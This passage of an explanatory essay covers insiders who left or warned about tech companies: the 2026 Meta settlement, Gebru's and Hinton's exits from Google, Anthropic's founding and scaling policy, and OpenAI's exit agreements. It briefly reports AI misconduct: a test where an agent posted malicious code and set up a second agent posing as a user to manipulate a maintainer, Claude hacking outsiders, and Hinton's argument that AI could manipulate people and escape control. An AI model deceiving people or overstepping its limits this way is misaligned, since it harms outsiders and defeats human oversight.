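The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had put profit ahead of safety, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record. Meta settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to testify. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement that day. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas reached a separate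 deal worth more than $1 billion.

Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The higher figure depends on rivals accepting similar rules. That is still only about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The new rules may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a midnight-to-6am block for users under eighteen, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop showing these users like counts, and must give an independent auditor wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general.

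Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury in Oakland never reached a verdict. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that critics fear some of the terms would be unconstitutional if a legislature or court imposed them. Meta accepted them voluntarily, so the states may have obtained protections that Congress could not have enacted. Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue.

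Haugen's papers helped start this process, but they were not the main evidence at its end. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages they obtained through discovery. Her leak gave investigators good reason to think such material existed and some idea of what to ask for.

### Did Meta become more secretive?

Haugen could copy unusually revealing research because Facebook had employed people to look for harm and let thousands of colleagues read their findings. In October 2021 the New York Times reported that the company had begun to close some internal discussion groups on safety to reduce leaks. This made another leak less likely, but also made it harder for worried employees on different teams to compare what they knew.

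Later whistleblowers described tighter control of Meta's research. In September 2025 four current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual reality products, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They said after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on children's safety. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager then told the researchers to delete the recording and the written record.

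Meta said the employees had selected documents to create a false narrative. Since the start of 2022, it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. It also said privacy laws required it to delete data collected from children under thirteen without a parent's consent. The number of studies is good evidence against a complete ban, which the researchers had not alleged, but it does not show whether lawyers had weakened the studies that went ahead.

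A court supplied some corroboration. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said it had not deleted any findings. The judge in Oakland also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege when she approved the 2026 settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

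Meta also used a contract against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta won an emergency order from an arbitrator that stopped her from promoting the book under a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company. She testified to the Senate the next month anyway, mainly about Facebook's dealings with China. Meta called her testimony false and divorced from reality.

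Haugen's leak probably made Meta more guarded, but it can't be the whole explanation. Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020, before she copied anything, and the tobacco lawyers Wigand described began vetting research four years before Williams's papers reached San Francisco. Both companies had reason to fear that a candid study would help someone sue them, whether an employee leaked it or a court ordered its release.

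## Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton after Google

Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton both left Google without taking a cache of company files like Haugen's. Gebru, who studied discrimination by AI systems, left in December 2020 after writing a paper that her managers did not want her to publish. Her departure became a rallying point for AI ethics, a field that concentrates on the harm AI systems already do. Hinton, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern AI, left in May 2023 and had only his own judgement of where the technology was heading. His departure gave AI safety advocates a famous voice on the danger that people will lose control of machines cleverer than they are. The two camps criticised each other sharply, partly over the departures.

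### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change the system from within, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, and later co-led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of writing. The title refers to the idea that such a model strings words together by probability without understanding them.

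MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks of large language models raised in the draft paper. Training them consumed a great deal of energy and money. The training text was too vast for anyone to check, so models could absorb racist and sexist language from it. The race for bigger models drew effort away from systems that might really understand language. Finally, the models' fluent text could fool people. The third point has held up worst, since much of the later progress in AI came from these models.

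Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. His objection had some merit on energy. The draft drew on a 2019 study whose most striking estimate, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one model, included an energy-intensive automated search for the best design. The study's estimate for training BERT, the language model in Google's search engine, was more than 400 times lower. But the draft mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias, and authors can usually add missing references without withdrawing a paper.

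The two sides also disagreed about procedure. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both accounts. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it. She said they only asked for updates for two months, then a senior manager ordered her to retract it, and she could not find out who had criticised it. Both accounts could be true. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. One researcher's experience isn't proof, but it suggests that Google treated Gebru's paper unusually strictly.

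### Did she resign?

Gebru sent her managers a list of conditions, including that they name everyone they had consulted, and said that if they didn't meet them, she would agree a last day and leave. She also emailed a group for women at Google, advising them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference" and to seek outside pressure. Google announced that it accepted her resignation and cut off her email while she was on holiday. She replied on Twitter that she had not resigned, Information Age reported. She has since told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that Google "unequivocally fired" her.

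Gebru had threatened to resign, and Google made her leave at once. The threat gave her no leverage because her managers evidently preferred to lose her. Whether she resigned or was fired matters less for her credibility than it might seem, because she had written her criticism of language models before she lost her job. Wigand's critics, by contrast, could say that dismissal had given him a grudge.

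### What Google changed

Gebru's colleagues reacted much more strongly than Google seems to have expected. By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The employees were only about 2% of Google's workforce, but few departing insiders get close to that much support from people still at the company. Her team asked Google to offer her a more senior job and to let the team's research challenge the company's short-term interests, according to Fortune (2020).

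Google finished an internal investigation into Gebru's departure in February 2021 but did not disclose the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that Dean apologised for how the company had handled her departure. Google promised to tie senior managers' pay partly to diversity goals, simplify its process for publishing research and handle sensitive departures differently. It also chose Marian Croak, a respected engineer who had not worked directly on AI ethics, to lead its work in that field.

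On the day of the apology, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Mitchell had reportedly used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to The National. Gebru complained in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* that Google was adopting some of what she had asked for without holding anyone accountable. The company had made concessions on how it treated staff, but it had not promised that they could publish criticism of its products, and outsiders gained no new power to check those products.

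Gebru told the Associated Press that she expected large technology companies to blacklist her, in an interview carried by Fortune (2022). In December 2021 she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). Alex Hanna, a colleague who had protested on her behalf, later joined her there. DAIR doesn't depend on an AI company for money, so it can criticise all of them. In October 2025, for example, it published a report on how Amazon uses technology to control its workers (DAIR, 2025). But it has to study AI from outside, without the access to unreleased models that Gebru had at Google.

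### Hinton's retirement

Hinton had worked at Google since 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. He told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving and spoke to chief executive Sundar Pichai before the news came out, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He told the New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* reports that he thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until 2022, when competition from Microsoft alarmed it. He then said on Twitter that Google had acted responsibly, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

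Hinton later called the story that he had left in order to tell the truth "a myth". In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he explained that he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that leaving simply made it easier to talk. A wealthy man who retires at 75 gives up little, so his exit was weak evidence of sincerity. His statement that part of him regretted his life's work is better evidence, because scientists have good reason to think well of what they invented.

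Korn reported for CNN that Hinton said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". A commentary in West Hawaii Today (2023) correctly objected that he had revealed nothing about what went on inside Google. His departure therefore gave regulators nothing to investigate.

On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 other signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, so Hinton could probably have signed it without leaving Google. The British government held an international summit on AI safety that November. The statement may have helped to put extinction on the agenda, but nobody can separate Hinton's influence from that of the other signatories or from the shock of ChatGPT.

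By 2025 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026 he hosted the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. (Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, warned at the same event of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.) Hinton compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. More than three years after leaving Google, he was relying on arguments anybody can assess, like this one, and hardly at all on inside knowledge.

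### Present harms and loss of control

The camps were already quarrelling when Hinton left. In March 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models cited "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Mitchell and two of their co-authors replied that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

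Their best argument is that talk of machines seizing power can obscure human responsibility by making the danger sound like something machines will do by themselves. When a biased system denies somebody medical care, there is a victim, a company that sold the system and a rule that could have prevented it. Gebru told The Guardian (2023) that humans decide whether any of these systems get built. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

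People who fear losing control of AI don't need to show that extinction is likely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed such fears, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Regulators can learn from a biased hiring system and fix the next one, but they may not get a second chance if they lose control of a superintelligent system. Hinton adds a reason to expect trouble: training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

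Meredith Whittaker, who says Google pushed her out in 2019 after she organised against a military contract, replied in 2023 that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's answer, in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), was that AI systems will have learned from books how to manipulate people and can get us to pull levers they can't reach themselves. Field reports that at the 2026 lectures Christiano described a test in which an AI agent posted malicious code on a public website, then set up a second agent, posing as a user, to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. By then, Hinton's worry had become less speculative. Such an incident is also a present harm for which a company is responsible, so both camps have a reason to want rules.

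When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru, he said her concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Whittaker called Hinton's exit an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She argued that senior people who keep quiet while a company punishes its critics tacitly accept the punishment. Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out in 2020.

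Whittaker and Mitchell's complaint was fair, since Google would have found it harder to ignore Hinton than a junior researcher, but his silence has no bearing on whether AI could escape control. Hinton's answer also overlooked part of Gebru's complaint, which was that Google had suppressed research into the dangers of its own products. A company that can suppress a paper on bias can do the same to research on loss of control.

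Some researchers were concerned about both AI's more immediate harms and its existential risks. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had warned about biased data and automated weapons for years before he turned to existential risk. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, said both kinds of risk needed urgent attention, VentureBeat reported.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

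*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the charge of distraction in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

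Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms mostly did not fall below the control group's, as they should have if the headlines also distracted people from those harms.

| Effect of catastrophic headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
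|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third experiment did not replicate it, despite a larger sample in which each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out a real effect in Britain.

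The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing that would require tracing grants and bills before and after 2023.

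Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, likewise argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way and that people worry more about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

### Why the two receptions differed

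These findings make it hard to explain Hinton's larger audience by the content of his warning alone. If the public worries more about present harms, Gebru should have had the advantage. Content probably mattered more to company executives than to the public. Altman and Hassabis could sign a sentence about extinction that accused nobody and required no immediate action from them, whereas Gebru was criticising a technology that Google was already selling.

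Hinton's friendly exit helps to explain why Google left him alone. He praised the company, so it had nothing to rebut, while Gebru accused it of censorship and racism, and much of the coverage became an argument about her employment. But she won far more visible support among Google's staff than he did. People who leave on hostile terms can evidently keep their colleagues' sympathy, at least when many of those colleagues share their complaint about how managers behave.

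Fame is the best single explanation of how widely people listened to Hinton. Bengio shared the Turing Award with him and had much the same worries. People took Bengio seriously even though he had never worked for a large technology company and had not resigned from anything, and he went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety for governments. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, thought the fear of extinction absurd, so fame was a poor guide to who was right.

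Two cases are too few to separate these causes from the others. ChatGPT appeared between the two departures, so Hinton, unlike Gebru, was warning people about something many of them had used. Gebru had been a critic before she joined Google, while Hinton was an inventor who had changed his mind, and the persuasion experiments suggest that people who change their minds are more convincing. Whittaker thinks race and sex mattered too, because the earliest warnings came largely from women, especially Black women, and people paid attention only when "the father" of the field agreed. An experiment could test each difference by giving the same warning to speakers who differed only in that respect, but it would still leave out the years Hinton spent inside Google without saying any of this in public.

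## Leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic

Gebru and Hinton left Google to work outside the big companies, but Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 to start a competitor. His sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and nearly a dozen colleagues left too, and they launched Anthropic in 2021. The founders kept building the technology they were worried about, arguing that a careful company at the frontier could make the others more careful. They have some evidence for this, though less than Anthropic's admirers tend to assume.

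### Why they left

Fortune gives the usual explanation, that the founders thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. According to The Decoder, Amodei has said that he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. By June 2026 he preferred to let the two companies' results matter more than "any drama about why who left what", Business Today (2026) reports.

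A Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima describes years of fighting over power and credit, much of it with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. Amodei considered quitting when Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. He was also angry that Brockman and Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, had arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language model project. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

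The two sides still disagree about what Altman said in one of their worst arguments. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a New Yorker report based on Amodei's notes. According to that report, Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting a coup and then denied having said so. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

These personal motives don't mean the founders' concern about safety was insincere. Somebody who thinks a technology could be catastrophic has good reason to care whether he can trust the person in charge of it. But some of the founders might have left even a careful company if they had disliked its leaders this much, so their departure was fairly weak evidence that OpenAI was dangerous. They also published no documents that outsiders could check.

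### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and publishes what it learns, and rivals then match it because researchers, customers and journalists like the practice. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

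This avoids the problem Hirschman saw with exit, because the candidate tells the company why it lost her. Anthropic has hired well, including Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems and joined Anthropic in 2024. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and he doesn't name a practice that a rival adopted after losing a candidate.

The best-known test is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous ability and required stricter safeguards as models reached each one. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies planned to test models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, and to tie their safeguards to the results. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped to offer an example that others could use.

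The order of publication and the similar design are consistent with imitation, but others were also pushing all three companies toward such policies. ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, was promoting them and had advised Anthropic on its policy. The British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before sixteen companies promised, at a second summit in Seoul, to publish one. The other two companies would probably have written something similar without Anthropic, perhaps later and in vaguer terms.

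*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Conceding a point to the other side makes the critic more believable, though the concession is still only an opinion.

The clearest gain for outside oversight that can be linked to the founders' departure is SB 53, which California passed in 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first big lab to endorse the bill, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The bill had a determined sponsor and might have passed without Anthropic's support. But because Anthropic already had a safety framework, it could tell legislators that the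 rules were workable with more authority than a campaign group.

### Another company in the race

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But in 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, its AI model, and the commercial race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Anthropic has since become one of the fastest-moving AI companies. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it has signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026), METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

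This doesn't settle how fast the field would be moving if the founders had stayed. The same people would have been building models at OpenAI, possibly faster because they were working together. But two companies raise more money than one, and each has to respond to the other's releases. I think Anthropic has probably sped the field up, especially since its models became good enough at programming to help build their successors.

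The strategy is worthwhile only if better practices outweigh the lost time. If, for illustration, the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and Anthropic's example cuts it by a tenth, to 9%, extra competition that raises the risk by a ninth would return it to 10%. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely. CA23 adds that Anthropic is likely to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs time for safety work, in which case being at the frontier would help very little.

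### What became of the pause

In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy said that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late |
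| May 2025 | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause, and added regular reports on overall risk |
| April 2026 | Let the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews of those reports |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released its first model under that security standard. The February 2026 change mattered most. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards but turned some future ones into industry-wide recommendations. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

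Anthropic's reason for the change fits poorly with the race to the top, because if rivals reliably copied its most important commitment, it would not have had to drop that commitment for fear of falling behind them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Imitation can also spread loopholes. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception.

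Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine complaints. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) describes Amodei's reply, which listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use for hacking. It also turned away companies under Chinese control. Amodei defended the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's points better, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the nine decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced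 Anthropic to make several of them.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build another. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. These steps are real restraint, but Anthropic chose their timing and can end them, whereas the 2023 commitment was meant to bind the company when pausing was inconvenient.

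### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge.

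SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It put costs on Anthropic and spared the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. A better example is the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in autumn 2026. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

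In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund a much bigger political group that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic's money gave supporters of regulation a chance to compete, but it also made AI safety easier to dismiss as one company's commercial cause. Researchers who want the same laws now have to answer that suspicion too, even if they have never worked for Anthropic.

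### What the founders' money does to their credibility

When the founders left OpenAI, they gave up senior jobs and risked failure, which was some evidence that they meant what they said. It was weaker evidence than leaving the industry would have been, because they gained control of a new company and a large share of it. But nobody in 2020 could have counted on what that share would be worth.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, raising about $81 billion in the largest offering on record. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after the first day's trading the company was worth $1.75 trillion and Dario Amodei was worth $22.7 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge is voluntary, and fulfilling it would still leave Amodei with about $4.5 billion.

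Listeners should therefore weigh Amodei's statements by whom they help. They should discount his assurances that Anthropic's products are safe. His warnings about AI in general are harder to judge, because the company presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, To Vima reports, and fear of those rivals may help it sell. A call for Anthropic itself to slow down is more believable because it goes against his interests, though perhaps less than it seems, since Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the new limits. The stock market filing has 93 pages on risks, including existential ones, but companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of.

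Anthropic has some protection against its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against profit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of its seven directors. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. NPR also values the 5,300 employees' shares at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, or at most $17 million per non-founder if the total includes the founders' stakes. A worried employee with that much money can easily afford to resign, but a public warning would put her unsold shares at risk.

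### What OpenAI lost

Dario Amodei was one of the few employees whose threat to leave OpenAI had reason to take seriously. He had won a promotion, direct access to Altman and an effective veto over who worked on language models. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railways would predict trouble for a company that lost its most influential critics together.

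The loss is easy to exaggerate, though. The Amodeis had used much of their influence to keep Brockman out of projects, and Dario's own team had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so his presence had hardly slowed OpenAI down. Other safety researchers stayed or arrived, including Leike, who joined in early 2021.

The departure may have mattered most in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. According to The Information, the board approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI, the board might have had a successor with a following among the staff, or he might have lost a fight with Altman long before. Instead, the board was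 asking the head of a rival company, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back.

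## OpenAI's former employees, exit agreements and the courts

OpenAI's safety researchers lost their strongest allies on the board when Altman returned in November 2023. Many of the researchers left over the following year, and several began to campaign for outside oversight of OpenAI. They quickly got OpenAI to change its contracts, and they probably had a small influence on a much bigger dispute over who controls the company. They had less success with their original complaint, that OpenAI was neglecting safety research.

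### Jan Leike's resignation

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and both resigned in the same week of May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

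OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power, so it was unusually easy to check whether the company delivered. Fortune (2024) reported within days that the team had never received what the company had promised. Altman conceded Leike's point that OpenAI had more to do. That summer, though, he described the promise as covering safety work across the whole company, which made it much harder for outsiders to check.

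Leike gave up little by leaving, since he joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work. The main reasons to believe him were that he had run the team and that his complaint was specific. He also told his remaining colleagues that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

Sutskever's farewell was friendlier. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He may well have meant it, but polite farewells became less reassuring three days later, when the public learned what OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign.

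### Equity in return for silence

The news outlet Vox published the terms on 17 May. According to a separation letter that Hasnain quotes from Vox's reporting, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that the papers also included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Some people had seven days to sign. Equity usually made up most of an employee's pay, so refusing could mean losing several years' earnings.

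Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was strong evidence that he was sincere, stronger than most resignations provide. A researcher who forfeits unvested shares loses money by leaving, whether or not she ever criticises the company. Kokotajlo could have left and kept his money, and he risked it only to keep the right to speak. He had no public following at the time, and he could not have known that OpenAI would back down and let him keep the money.

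Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents signed by Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but that would be a poor excuse for the provision.

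On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Confidentiality agreements remained, so those released could now criticise OpenAI but still could not publish its confidential documents.

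OpenAI probably moved quickly because this complaint mattered to nearly everyone who worked there. Vox's second report, reprinted by North County Cruisers, said the news had caused a firestorm inside the company. Even engineers who thought fears about AI were silly had shares they expected to keep. Fewer employees had a stake in Leike's complaint about computing power, and OpenAI did not restore his team.

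The agreements also change what outsiders should conclude from the silence of people who left earlier. In the earlier example of a lab of 3,000 people, an outsider expects one public resignation if there is no grave danger and three if there is. If nobody speaks out, she should lower her estimate of the danger from 20% to about 3%. But if a contract silences four out of five of those who would have spoken, the expected numbers fall to 0.2 and 0.6, and the same silence should lower her estimate only to about 14%.

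### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed as former OpenAI employees. Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, while Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

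The signatories argued that labs know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
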